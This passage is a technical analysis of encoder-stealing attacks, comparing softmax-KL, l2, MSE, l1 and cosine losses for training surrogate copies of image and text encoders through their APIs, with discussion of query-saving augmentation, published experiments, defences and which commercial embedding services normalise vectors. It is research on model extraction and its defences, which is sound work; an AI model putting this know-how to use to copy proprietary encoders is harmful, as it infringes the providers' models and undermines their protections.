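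Guan and colleagues describe a related problem in distillation between classifiers. KL divergence weights each class by the teacher's probability, so the many classes with low probabilities have little effect on the student's training. They added a second loss that rewards putting the classes in the right order, which raised accuracy over plain distillation by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points across five pairs of different networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The gains are modest, perhaps because the neglected classes are unlikely to be correct anyway. But a low feature value doesn't mean that something is unlikely. If a feature is high for trucks and near zero for cats, a near-zero value is useful evidence that the picture shows a cat.

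Softmax also treats features as if they were mutually exclusive classes, so increasing one feature's value lowers the outputs for the others. An encoder has no such constraint, and a picture can have high values for many features at once.

### A downstream classifier misled by these errors

Suppose a customer has trained a linear classifier on the target's vectors, and it answers "cat" when $x_2 - 2x_3$ is above zero. The target's vector gives $2 - 0 = 2$, so the classifier answers "cat". The table shows what happens if an attacker gives the classifier vectors from three different surrogates for the same picture.

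| Surrogate's vector | Error $d$ | KL divergence | $\ell_2$ distance | $x_2 - 2x_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 5, 3) | (3, 3, 3) | 0 | 5.20 | −1 | Not cat |
| (8, 0, 2) | (0, −2, 2) | 0.0043 | 2.83 | −4 | Not cat |
| (6, 2, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | 0.0122 | 2.00 | 2 | Cat |

KL divergence ranks the three surrogates in the opposite order to $\ell_2$ distance, and the one it ranks worst is the only one that gives the right answer. The vectors and classifier are invented, so they show only that this can happen, not how often.

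A small enough KL divergence guarantees that two classifiers predict the same class, but for feature vectors this means only that the same feature is largest. KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee about distance. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove that if every probability in both models is at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below one third, the squared distance between centred logits is at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. (Their theorem averages over inputs, but it also applies to a single one.) For the swapped vector (8, 0, 2), $\tau$ is 0.00033 and the bound is about 3,300, while the true squared distance is 8.

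A good objection to the table is that the surrogate usually gets its own new downstream classifier when it is tested. If the surrogate added 3 to every feature of every picture, the new classifier could cancel this by changing its constant term. If the surrogate always swapped the second and third features, the new classifier could swap their weights. Even if the amount added to all of a picture's features varied from picture to picture, the damage would be limited, because a classifier whose weights sum to zero isn't affected by such a shift.

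The errors that do lasting harm are those that vary inconsistently between pictures, because no fixed set of weights can undo them. A loss that hardly penalises errors in low features does little to prevent these. But whether they occur also depends on the network and the training, so algebra alone isn't enough to predict them.

Nielsen and colleagues have some evidence that retraining doesn't always help, though their students learned from class scores rather than feature vectors. They trained a teacher network on synthetic bird pictures with 33 classes of bird and 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. They then trained student networks to match the teacher's outputs, using either KL divergence or a distance between logits. To test what the students had learned, they trained new linear classifiers to read the attributes from each student's internal vectors. For the KL students,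 these classifiers barely beat the 3% accuracy expected from guessing. For students trained on $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of absolute differences, they came within 17 percentage points of the teacher. The KL students were still better at naming the birds.

This fits the idea that a KL loss can preserve a classifier's answers without preserving the underlying vectors. However, the KL students also had a higher KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained on distances. Part of their problem was therefore that training had not fully minimised the KL loss, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of what the loss fails to penalise.

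### Feature scale and temperature

The argument against softmax and KL divergence is limited because the constant shift is only one direction out of 512. If a surrogate's errors were spread evenly over all directions, the shift would account for about 0.2% of the squared error on average. An attacker could also prevent the shift by penalizing the difference between the two vectors' means.

The exponential weighting can do more damage, but it depends on the size of the features. Take a vector of 512 features in which one is 8 and the rest are 0. The large feature has a weight about 3,000 times that of any other. If the large feature is 1 instead of 8, the ratio is only 2.7. When all the weights are nearly equal, each is close to $1/K$ and the variance formula becomes

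$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac{1}{2K}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average error. This is a squared distance with the shift removed, the same loss that distillation approaches at high temperature.

Dividing both vectors by a temperature $T$ before the softmax shrinks the features. At $T=10$, the target (8, 2, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0), with softmax weights of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22. The KL divergence is now 0.0100 for the swapped vector (8, 0, 2) and 0.0050 for (6, 2, 0), so the loss ranks these two in the same order as $\ell_2$ distance. The shifted vector (11, 5, 3) still has a KL divergence of zero.

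Kim and colleagues also show that as the temperature approaches zero, the gradient, suitably rescaled, depends only on which logit is largest in each network. For an encoder with very large features, softmax and KL divergence therefore behave much like the hard-label method. Temperature also affected accuracy in their distillation experiments with class logits, where all five student networks were more accurate in the infinite-temperature limit than at $T=1$, by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

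Predicting how badly the softmax loss will do on a real encoder requires knowing the typical size of the encoder's features. Liu and colleagues don't report this for their encoders, but they did test rounding as a defence. Rounding every feature to one decimal place lowered the accuracy of the target's own downstream classifiers on traffic signs by 8 to 10 percentage points, while rounding to two decimals lowered it by less than half a point. Much of the useful information must therefore have been in differences of less than 0.1, which suggests that many of the features were small.

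Liu and colleagues measured a stolen accuracy of 9.5% with this method at $T=1$, against 79.4% for their own attack. If the largest features were small too, the weights would have been fairly even, and exponential weighting would be a poor explanation for this failure. Another possible cause is the factor $1/K$ in the formula above. With 512 nearly equal weights, the gradient on each feature is roughly 512 times smaller than that of half the squared distance, so a learning rate chosen for a distance loss could leave the surrogate almost untrained. However, the rounding results don't rule out a few very large features among many small ones, which would make the weights uneven and exponential weighting a plausible explanation again.

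An attacker who receives raw features can avoid both problems by choosing a suitable temperature and learning rate. With a high enough temperature, a rescaled loss and a penalty on the difference in means, softmax and KL divergence would closely approximate the squared distance between the two vectors, which the attacker could have used from the start.

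## Distance losses that compare feature vectors directly

A distance loss takes the two feature vectors as they are, with no softmax, and measures how far apart they lie. As before, $t$ is the target's vector, $s$ the surrogate's and $d = s - t$ the error, and $\|s\| = \sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$ is the length of a vector. The usual choices are then

$$\ell_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2},\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i d_i^2,\qquad \ell_1 = \sum_i |d_i|,\qquad \text{cosine distance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\|s\|\,\|t\|}.$$

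MSE is mean squared error. Some papers also use mean absolute error (MAE), which is the $\ell_1$ distance divided by $K$. The fraction in the last formula is $\cos\theta$, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Liu and colleagues leave out the 1 and use $-\cos\theta$, which doesn't change training.

The table applies all four to the target vector (8, 2, 0). KL divergence ranked the last three surrogates in the wrong order.

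| Surrogate's vector | $\ell_2$ | MSE | $\ell_1$ | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 4.12 | 5.67 | 5 | 0 |
| (11, 5, 3) | 5.20 | 9.00 | 9 | 0.045 |
| (8, 0, 2) | 2.83 | 2.67 | 4 | 0.059 |
| (6, 2, 0) | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.003 |

The vector (4, 1, 0) is half the target, so it points in the same direction and has a cosine distance of zero. The other three distances are zero only for an exact copy. Cosine distance therefore misses errors that multiply every feature by the same positive number, just as KL divergence after softmax misses errors that add the same number to every feature.

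A small $\ell_2$ distance limits how much a downstream linear classifier's score can change. If the classifier has weights $w$, replacing $t$ with $s$ changes its score by $\sum_i w_i d_i$, whose size is at most $\|w\|$ times the $\ell_2$ distance. The classifier in the earlier example answered "cat" when $x_2 - 2x_3$ was above zero, and the target's vector scored 2. Its weights have length $\sqrt5$, so any surrogate vector less than $2/\sqrt5 \approx 0.89$ from the target's also gets the answer "cat". Similarly, by Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence limits how much class probabilities can differ.

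A stolen encoder can be useful even when its feature vectors are far from the target's. If it swaps the same two features on every picture, the $\ell_2$ distance is large, but a new downstream classifier could undo the swap. Distance losses are therefore stricter than a thief needs. This is a small disadvantage, since the thief can see where each feature belongs from the target's vector.

### How the distances differ in training

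For a single picture, $\ell_2$ and MSE have the same minimum, and their gradients point the same way. The $\ell_2$ gradient is $d/\|d\|$, which has length 1 however large the error is. The MSE gradient is $2d/K$, which grows in proportion to the error, so badly copied pictures influence training more than well copied ones.

The $\ell_1$ gradient is +1 or −1 for every feature that is wrong. An error of 4 in one feature and an error of 1 in each of four features both give an $\ell_1$ distance of 4, while their $\ell_2$ distances are 4 and 2. Training with $\ell_2$ therefore favours many small errors over one large error, and training with $\ell_1$ has no such preference.

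The relation between $\ell_2$ and cosine distance is exact. Expanding the square gives

$$\|s-t\|^2 = \big(\|s\|-\|t\|\big)^2 + 2\,\|s\|\,\|t\|\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

The first term is the error in length, and the second is the cosine distance, weighted by the lengths of the two vectors. For (4, 1, 0), the squared distance is 17, all of it from the first term. For (8, 0, 2), which is as long as the target, the squared distance is 8, all of it from the second term.

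### Two experiments with opposite rankings

Liu and colleagues compared three of these distances on their own encoders, keeping the rest of their attack fixed. The accuracies below, in percent, are for traffic signs.

| Target's training data | Target accuracy | Stolen, cosine | Stolen, $\ell_1$ | Stolen, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 75.0 | 59.1 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| Food101 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
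| CIFAR10 | 80.7 | 61.1 | 74.5 | 79.4 |

The $\ell_2$ distance did best on all three targets, beating $\ell_1$ by 2 to 5 percentage points and cosine distance by 15 to 18. Even cosine distance, the weakest of the three, did far better than the 9.5% that softmax and cross-entropy reached on the CIFAR10 encoder.

Liu and colleagues say cosine distance performs poorly because it ignores vector length, so a surrogate can reach the lowest possible loss and still return a vector very different from the target's. That is correct, but it doesn't mean accuracy must suffer. If the surrogate halved every vector, a new downstream classifier could compensate by doubling its weights. Even if the scaling factor varied from picture to picture, a linear classifier with no constant terms would still give the same answers. The explanation holds only if the length of the target's vectors contains information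 about traffic signs that their direction lacks. One could check this by rescaling the target's own vectors to length 1 and training a downstream classifier on them, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

The evaluation may also have put cosine distance at a disadvantage. Every downstream classifier trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) at one fixed learning rate. Training time strongly affected accuracy, which on the CIFAR10 target was 65.5% after 100 epochs, 78.0% after 300 and 80.7% after 500. Cosine distance does not constrain the length of the surrogate's vectors. If they were short, the classifier would learn more slowly and could score badly even if all the directions were right.

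Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller gap, between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, arises because $\ell_1$ produces sparse errors, with some features exactly right and others far off. This fits the arithmetic above, but they give no measurements of the errors. Ordinary training choices can also change accuracy by as much as this gap. Training the CIFAR10 surrogate for 200 epochs instead of 100 raised its accuracy by 2.3 points, and halving the learning rate lowered it by 3.2. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three distances, although with 512 features the $\ell_1$ gradient is about 23 times as long as the $\ell_2$ gradient.

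Cong, He and Zhang (2022) found the opposite ranking in *SSLGuard*, a paper on watermarking encoders. They copied three public ResNet-50 encoders, which return 2,048 features, by sending each one 50,000 unlabelled STL10 pictures. Cosine similarity beat both MAE and MSE in most settings. The gap was widest for an encoder trained with MoCo v2, a contrastive method. Classifiers built on that encoder reached 71% to 94% accuracy on four tasks, while those built on its MAE and MSE copies all stayed below 50%.

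Cong and colleagues credit the normalising effect of cosine similarity, which removes differences in length before comparing the vectors. But distances that include length can also work well. Liu and colleagues used $\ell_2$ distance to copy three encoders that they had trained with MoCo, and the copies reached 78% to 84% accuracy on traffic signs, close to the targets' 79% to 82%. Dziedzic and colleagues used MSE with 9,000 queries to copy a CIFAR10 encoder. Their copy reached 75.5% on CIFAR10, 64.8% on STL10 and 58.8% on house numbers, compared with the target's 79.0%, 67.9% and 65.1%. With the same queries, a loss based on Wasserstein distance, which was designed for comparing probability distributions, reached only 63.9%, 50.8% and 49.5%.

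The size of the gradient may account for part of the disagreement. MAE and MSE both divide by the number of features, so with 2,048 features the MAE gradient has a length of about 0.02, compared with 1 for the $\ell_2$ distance that Liu and colleagues used. The MSE gradient is smaller still unless the errors are large. The cosine gradient has length $\sin\theta/\|s\|$, which doesn't shrink as features are added unless the vectors also get longer. An optimiser that rescales gradients, such as Adam, would cancel most of the difference. The two experiments also differ in their targets, downstream tasks, number of queries and use of augmented images, so they don't show which distance is best in general.

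### Services that return vectors of length one

The disagreement mostly disappears if every vector has length 1. Setting $\|s\| = \|t\| = 1$ in the formula above leaves

$$\|s-t\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

Squared $\ell_2$ distance is then twice the cosine distance. BYOL, a self-supervised method that trains one network to predict another's output, uses this squared distance as its loss. Plain $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of that loss, so it ranks candidate vectors in the same order as cosine distance. But its gradients differ in size, and training with it may not give the same result.

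Many commercial services return vectors of length 1. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* states that its vectors have length 1 by default, even when the customer asks for a shortened version. Voyage AI, which sells text and image encoders, also normalises its vectors to length 1. Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for its Gemini service, states that the default vectors of 3,072 numbers are always normalised. The newer model, gemini-embedding-2, also normalises shortened vectors, but gemini-embedding-001 does not. AWS's *Amazon Titan Embeddings G1* describes an optional normalisation setting that is on by default. Cohere lists cosine similarity, dot product and Euclidean distance as suitable for its embed-v5.0-pro model, but that doesn't show whether the vectors have length 1.

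If a service normalises its feature vectors, their lengths contain no information, so Liu and colleagues' reason for preferring $\ell_2$ doesn't apply. The surrogate can normalise its outputs too, and squared $\ell_2$ distance is then twice the cosine distance. Lengths would rarely matter for text search anyway. *Embedding Inference Attack* notes that the most common measure for ranking documents is cosine similarity, which ignores length.

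Normalising vectors to length 1 also changes the argument against using softmax and KL divergence. Two features of such a vector can differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so no softmax weight can be more than about 4.1 times another. In a vector of 3,072 numbers, the typical feature has a magnitude of about 0.018, so most of the weights are nearly equal. The loss is then close to the squared distance between the vectors, after removing any constant shift, divided by 6,144. Its gradient is therefore tiny, which would be a bigger problem than any neglect of low-valued features.

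### One stored vector for many versions of a picture

Choosing a distance still leaves the question of which pairs of vectors to compare. The attack in *StolenEncoder* starts with the obvious pairs, the target's stored vector and the surrogate's vector for each picture $x$ in the surrogate dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \text{dist}\big(f_t(x),\, f_s(x)\big).$$

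Here "dist" can be any of the distances above, and Liu and colleagues use $\ell_2$ by default. This term alone gave a much weaker copy, because a few thousand pictures are not many for training an encoder. The standard remedy is data augmentation. Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be a randomly changed copy of $x$. The surrogate should match the target on these copies as well:

$$\mathcal{L}'_{\text{aug}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \text{dist}\big(f_t(\mathcal{A}(x)),\, f_s(\mathcal{A}(x))\big).$$

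Augmentation requires many queries because it works best with a new random copy of each picture in every epoch, and the attacker has to send each copy to the target. Over $e$ epochs, the copies take $e|\mathcal{D}|$ queries and the originals take another $|\mathcal{D}|$, for a total of $(e+1)|\mathcal{D}|$.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by comparing the surrogate's vector for the changed copy with the vector they already have for the original:

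$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \text{dist}\big(f_t(x),\, f_s(\mathcal{A}(x))\big),
\qquad
\min_{f_s}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}.$$

$\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Accuracy rose with $\lambda$ and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues chose 20, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the changed copies. The target now receives only $|\mathcal{D}|$ queries, however long training lasts. With 2,500 pictures and 100 epochs, the total falls from 252,500 queries to 2,500, and the cost at the price Clarifai charged falls from 808 dollars to 8.

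The shortcut depends on how the target was trained. Contrastive learning rewards an encoder for treating two variants of a picture alike, so $f_t(\mathcal{A}(x))$ should be close to $f_t(x)$. For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ distance, the triangle inequality shows what the approximation can cost:

$$\big|\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}} - \mathcal{L}'_{\text{aug}}\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \text{dist}\big(f_t(x),\, f_t(\mathcal{A}(x))\big).$$

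The error is at most the average distance that augmentation moves the target's vector. If augmentation never moved the vector, the two losses would be equal.

Real encoders can produce different feature vectors for variants of the same image. SimCLR applies its loss to the output of an extra network that developers later discard, and the loss compares only the directions of vectors. The feature vectors that a customer receives can therefore differ in length and in ways that the extra network filtered out. The surrogate dataset may also contain pictures unlike anything in the target's training data. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, argue for this reason that the similarity between variants' vectors is only "of a modest degree". They made 500 altered patches from each of five images and passed them through an encoder trained on CIFAR10. In a two-dimensional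 plot of the resulting vectors, some patches landed far from the other patches of their own image or near patches of another image.

Their remedy is to query the target with about ten altered copies of each picture and use the average of the resulting vectors as the fixed goal for training. The average is a natural choice because it has the smallest total squared distance to those vectors. This takes about ten queries per picture, far fewer than querying the target once per picture in every epoch.

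Five images and a flattened plot are weak evidence of how much the problem hurts a surrogate, but Liu and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained surrogates of the CIFAR10 encoder with either reused vectors or the true vectors for the changed copies of each picture, then measured accuracy on traffic signs. With 2,500 pictures, accuracy was 79.2% with reused vectors and 79.1% with true vectors. With 1,500 pictures, it was 77.7% and 76.7%. Getting the true vectors took about a hundred times as many queries and did not improve accuracy. An average of ten vectors might still beat both methods, because a single vector for a changed copy can be just as unrepresentative as the vector for the original.

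The attacker's augmentations don't seem to need to match the target's. OpenAI trained its CLIP image encoder on pictures paired with text, using only random cropping as augmentation. Liu and colleagues copied CLIP with flips, colour changes and greyscale, and downstream classifiers built on the copy kept at least 93% of their accuracy. Using these augmentations would be riskier with an encoder whose vectors depend strongly on colour or orientation, because the loss would train the surrogate to ignore differences that the target records.

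### Matching dimensions and choosing a scale

A classifier has one output per class, so the attacker gives the surrogate the same number. An encoder's output length depends on its design. A standard ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 returns 512 features, while a ResNet-50 returns 2,048. None of the distances above is defined for vectors of different lengths.

The attacker can choose a surrogate with the right output length. The 2023 attack on sentence encoders described in *Embedding Inference Attack* started from a public model with the target's architecture or, failing that, the same number of output dimensions. The attacker can instead add a projection, an extra layer that converts one length into another. Cong and colleagues added a linear layer from 512 to 2,048 dimensions to their smaller surrogates. This layer's outputs all lie in a 512-dimensional slice of the larger space, so an exact match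 may be impossible. The loss in accuracy was moderate. Against a SimCLR target with 78.3% accuracy on STL10, a ResNet-18 surrogate with the extra layer reached 72.8%, and a ResNet-50 surrogate, which didn't need the layer, reached 75.9%. Part of the gap between the two surrogates probably comes from the ResNet-50 being a larger network.

A copy can also be useful with fewer dimensions than the original. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, trained copies of text encoders from OpenAI and Cohere for less than $300. Some copies returned shorter vectors than the targets but were still competitive at document search. This may be possible because shortening an encoder's vectors can reduce its performance only slightly. Google reports that gemini-embedding-001 scores 68.16 on a standard benchmark with 2,048 dimensions and 67.99 with 768.

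A feature vector can have any length, so an attacker copying an encoder must also decide whether the surrogate should reproduce that length. This decision doesn't arise with a classifier, because softmax puts every set of class scores on the same scale. Cosine distance leaves length out, $\ell_2$ distance includes it, and Wu and colleagues penalise errors in angle and length together.

Individual features can also differ in scale, and none of these losses corrects for that. If one feature ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 0.1, an error of a tenth of the range adds 1 to the squared distance for the first and 0.0001 for the second, so training concentrates on the first. A downstream classifier may still depend on the second, since it can give a small feature a large weight. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over the surrogate dataset would even out their influence, but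 it would also magnify any small feature that is mostly noise.

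## Experiments that transfer classifier-stealing methods to encoders

Papers on encoder stealing usually compare their method with an older attack on classifiers, adapted to feature vectors. Liu and colleagues tried two adaptations, one with a classification loss and one with a distance loss, and both did badly. In their introduction, they attribute the poor results to the loss, but that can explain only the result of the adaptation that kept the classification loss.

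### Softmax and KL divergence on real encoders

Liu and colleagues report one test of a classification loss, in a few sentences on related work. They applied softmax to the feature vectors of both encoders and trained the surrogate by distillation at a temperature of 1. The target was a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR10 with SimCLR, the surrogate was a ResNet-34, and the queries were 2,500 ImageNet images. A traffic-sign classifier built on this surrogate reached 9.54% accuracy, compared with 79.43% for one built on a surrogate trained with their full method.

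The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, so random guessing would give 2.3% accuracy. The classes differ in size, so always answering with the most common sign would give about 6%. The distilled surrogate beat both figures, but not by enough to be useful.

Sha and colleagues also copied a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10 and tested the copies on CIFAR10's ten classes, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. With queries also from CIFAR10, a surrogate trained with KL divergence reached 20.3% accuracy and 21.3% agreement, while one trained with mean squared error reached 79.0% accuracy and 78.5% agreement. With queries from STL10, accuracy was 16.2% for KL divergence and 50.0% for mean squared error. With 10,000 test pictures, sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the KL surrogates had learned something, though very little. The comparison is in the paper's supplement, where KL divergence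 gets one row of a table. They included KL divergence because distillation resembles model stealing.

Wu and colleagues also copied a CIFAR10 encoder trained with SimCLR, but got a very different result. They used 2,500 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. While testing the parts of their own loss, they trained one surrogate with KL divergence alone and another with mean squared error alone. KL divergence did better on all seven downstream tasks, with an average accuracy of 70.6% against 61.0%. On traffic signs it reached 57.0%, or 92% of the target's accuracy.

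| Experiment | Source of queries | Downstream task | Random guessing | Classification loss | Distance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ImageNet | Traffic signs | 2.3 | 9.5 | 79.4 |
| Sha and colleagues | CIFAR10 | CIFAR10 | 10 | 20.3 | 79.0 |
| Sha and colleagues | STL10 | CIFAR10 | 10 | 16.2 | 50.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR10 | 10 | 77.4 | 65.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | Traffic signs | 2.3 | 57.0 | 32.8 |

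All figures are accuracies in percent. The distance loss is $\ell_2$ in the first row and mean squared error in the others.

Cosine similarity still looks like the better choice for an attacker, since it beat KL divergence on six of the seven tasks in the same experiment and averaged 72.5%. But a surrogate trained with KL divergence can be a decent copy, so the loss alone can't explain results as low as 9.5% or 20.3%.

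The experiments also differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues trained the surrogate towards their ten-vector averages, which took 25,000 queries. They showed it five altered versions of each picture in every epoch and used the Adam optimiser. After each epoch they tested the surrogate on CIFAR10 with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and they kept the best version, which would protect them if training went wrong late on. They don't say what temperature they used for KL divergence or whether they rescaled the vectors first. Their contrastive loss uses a temperature of 0.07, but applies it to cosine similarities, which is a different calculation.

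### Are the failures as bad as the mathematics predicts?

According to the KL derivation, the effect of the softmax loss depends on the size of the features. If a few features are much larger than the rest, the loss mostly trains the surrogate to match which feature is largest. If the softmax weights are nearly equal, the loss is close to a squared distance with a very small gradient. Neither case implies that a newly trained downstream classifier should do almost no better than guessing.

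Liu and colleagues tested the defence that sets all but the largest feature to zero, and trained surrogates on the resulting vectors. These vectors contain only the position and value of the largest feature, which is little more information than a label contains. With the same target and traffic-sign task, the surrogate still reached 21.1%. If distillation had failed only because softmax hid all but a few dominant features, its result would more likely have been near 20% than 9.5%.

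When the weights are nearly equal, training may move too slowly. Dziedzic and colleagues trained two CIFAR10 encoders from different random starts and found that their vectors were 34.1 apart in $\ell_2$ distance on average, a typical difference of about 1.5 in each of the 512 features. If an untrained surrogate starts about that far from the target, the gradient of the KL loss has a length of roughly $34.1/512 \approx 0.07$, while the gradient of $\ell_2$ distance always has length 1.

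A gradient 15 times smaller would slow training a lot, but probably not enough to explain the 9.5% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues cut the learning rate of their full method to a tenth, accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 72.2%. Training for just ten epochs at the normal rate still gave 51.1%. Unlike the $\ell_2$ gradient, the KL gradient keeps shrinking as the surrogate improves, so this comparison somewhat understates the slowdown.

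The estimate also applies a scale measured on one set of encoders to another. If the features of Liu's encoder were also around 1.5, the weights wouldn't be nearly equal, since a feature of 3 would get 20 times the weight of a feature of 0. Their tests of defences give only weak evidence about the encoder's scale. In one test, they added a deliberately harmful change of length up to 5 to each of the target's vectors, and downstream classifiers trained on the altered vectors still reached 80.4% accuracy. Accuracy would probably have been lower if the original vectors were only one or two units long, but the classifiers might have learned to ignore a change that was similar for every picture.

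The distilled surrogate's downstream classifier reached only 9.5%, and even bad encoders usually support better classifiers than that. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a VGG19 network on CIFAR10 as an alternative target. It turned out to be a poor encoder, but its traffic-sign classifier still reached 26.9%. The 9.5% result suggests that the surrogate returned almost the same vector for every picture, or that something went wrong between the surrogate and its downstream classifier.

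The downstream classifier may have received the surrogate's softmax outputs. Liu and colleagues describe the student as the stolen encoder plus softmax, but don't say which output they passed to the classifier. Softmax outputs over 512 features average about 0.002, and a classifier with a learning rate of 0.0001 would learn very slowly from inputs that small. This would be a flaw in the evaluation, and the surrogate's raw vectors might have worked much better.

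A difference in optimiser could also plausibly explain why the papers disagree, but none of them tests this. Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so the factor of $1/512$ would have done little harm in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The pseudocode in *StolenEncoder* uses a plain gradient step, which scales directly with the factor. Sha and colleagues give a learning rate and a batch size but don't name an optimiser.

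### Using the feature vector as the label

The more common adaptation trains the surrogate on the target's vectors with a distance loss. Liu and colleagues get this attack by setting $\lambda = 0$ in their objective, which removes the altered pictures. They call it a generalisation of classifier stealing because attacks on classifiers also use the target's output as the label.

They compared it with their full method and with an attacker who never contacts the target and instead trains an encoder with SimCLR on the same few pictures. The table gives the percentage accuracy on traffic signs for copies of the CIFAR10 encoder, whose own accuracy was 80.7%.

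| Method | Uses the target's vectors | Alters the pictures | 1,500 pictures | 2,500 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ distance, original pictures only | Yes | No | 44.5 | 51.5 |
| SimCLR, no queries | No | Yes | 66.4 | 71.4 |
| $\ell_2$ distance, original and altered pictures | Yes | Yes | 77.7 | 79.2 |

An attacker who bought 2,500 vectors and trained only on the original pictures got a worse encoder than one who bought none and trained with SimCLR. The problem was too little variety in the training data rather than the vectors, since the full method used the same vectors and the same distance loss and did far better than both. In the simple attack, the surrogate was trained on the same 2,500 pictures in each of 100 epochs. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters and had only 1.28 million recorded numbers to fit, so it can match the recorded vectors closely without learning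 to encode new pictures well. The SimCLR encoder saw new random versions of every picture, and presumably trained for 1,000 epochs, since it had the same settings as the target.

Almost any augmentation fixes most of the problem. Liu and colleagues tried all 15 combinations of four kinds of augmentation, and even the worst combination raised accuracy from 51.5% to 71.5%. Random horizontal flips alone, which add only one mirror image per picture, raised it to 76.9%, and colour changes alone raised it to 78.5%.

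Part of this gain may come from larger training steps. In the full method $\lambda$ is 20, so the two loss terms have a total weight of 21, whereas the version without augmentation has a weight of 1. With the plain gradient step in the pseudocode and an unchanged learning rate, that version's steps would be up to 21 times smaller. Adam would remove most of this difference. A fairer comparison would keep the total weight at 21 and replace the altered pictures with the originals.

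The 51.5% is not evidence against classification losses, because the attack that produced it doesn't use one. But it makes the distillation result harder to interpret, because Liu and colleagues ran distillation in their default settings without saying whether the surrogate also trained on altered pictures. If it did, the 9.5% should be compared with 79.4%, and the change of loss accounts for about 70 percentage points. If it didn't, the 9.5% should be compared with 51.5%, and the change accounts for 42 points.

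In the experiment by Sha and colleagues, the attack with mean squared error used no augmentation and still beat KL divergence by 59 points with CIFAR10 queries and 34 with STL10 queries. A lack of augmentation therefore can't explain why KL divergence did so much worse, though a badly chosen temperature or learning rate still could.

### How the choice of pictures changes the result

Distance losses work well without augmentation when the attacker has enough suitable pictures. In Sha and colleagues' experiment, changing only the surrogate dataset from CIFAR10, the target's own training data, to STL10 lowered the simple attack's accuracy from 79.0% to 50.0%. The attack from *StolenEncoder*, which augments the pictures, reached 80.8% with CIFAR10 and 76.7% with STL10. Augmentation therefore added about 2 points with CIFAR10 and 27 points with STL10.

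Dziedzic and colleagues found the same pattern with mean squared error and no augmentation. Their surrogate came within 3.5 points of the target on CIFAR10 after 9,000 queries with CIFAR10 pictures. When they queried the same target with photographs of house numbers instead, the surrogate reached 36.1% with 500 photographs, 59.3% with 10,000 and 61.6% with 50,000. They suspect that small query sets do badly because their attack lacks helpful assumptions like those augmentation provides.

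Traffic signs seem especially sensitive to these conditions. Wu and colleagues repeated the simple attack on their own CIFAR10 encoder with 2,500 pictures. The surrogate kept 96% of the target's accuracy on handwritten digits, 63% on CIFAR10 and only 20% on traffic signs. The target's accuracy on traffic signs was 61.8%, so the surrogate's was about 12.6%, close to the 9.5% that Liu and colleagues got from distillation, even though the simple attack used neither softmax nor cross-entropy. A very low score on traffic signs can therefore have causes other than a classification loss.

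Liu and colleagues reached 51.5% with nominally the same attack and the same number of pictures. Their surrogate was a larger network, and they trained a downstream classifier with two hidden layers for 500 epochs, while Wu and colleagues trained a linear classifier for 100. Wu's target also scored 19 points lower on traffic signs than Liu's, so Liu's easier evaluation probably accounts for some of the gap between the surrogates. It would therefore be a mistake to compare losses across papers, even when the dataset and the number of queries are the same.

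The SimCLR baseline also measures how much these attacks gain from querying the target. Using the target's vectors improved accuracy over training without them by 7.8 points with 2,500 pictures and by 11.3 points with 1,500. These are the gains for an attacker who already knows how to train an encoder, and they are much smaller than the 28 or 33 points by which the full method beats the version without augmentation.

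### Missing controls

The three direct tests of a classification loss on feature vectors, dating from 2022 to 2024, contradict each other, and the contradiction remains unexplained. No replication from 2025 or 2026 has been found. *BESA* (2025) reviews both *StolenEncoder* and the attack by Sha and colleagues, but it focuses on stealing encoders that add disturbances to their outputs.

Reporting the size of the target's features would help, because feature size and temperature together determine what the softmax loss measures. One summary is the effective number of features, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ are the softmax weights. It ranges from 1, when a single feature has all the weight, to 512, when all the weights are equal.

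An attacker can control this number by standardising the features, which means subtracting each feature's average over the surrogate dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. The attacker can store both numbers and convert the surrogate's outputs back later. Suppose the $K$ standardised values for a picture roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of $e^{x/T}$ is then $e^{1/(2T^2)}$ and the average of $e^{2x/T}$ is $e^{2/T^2}$, so

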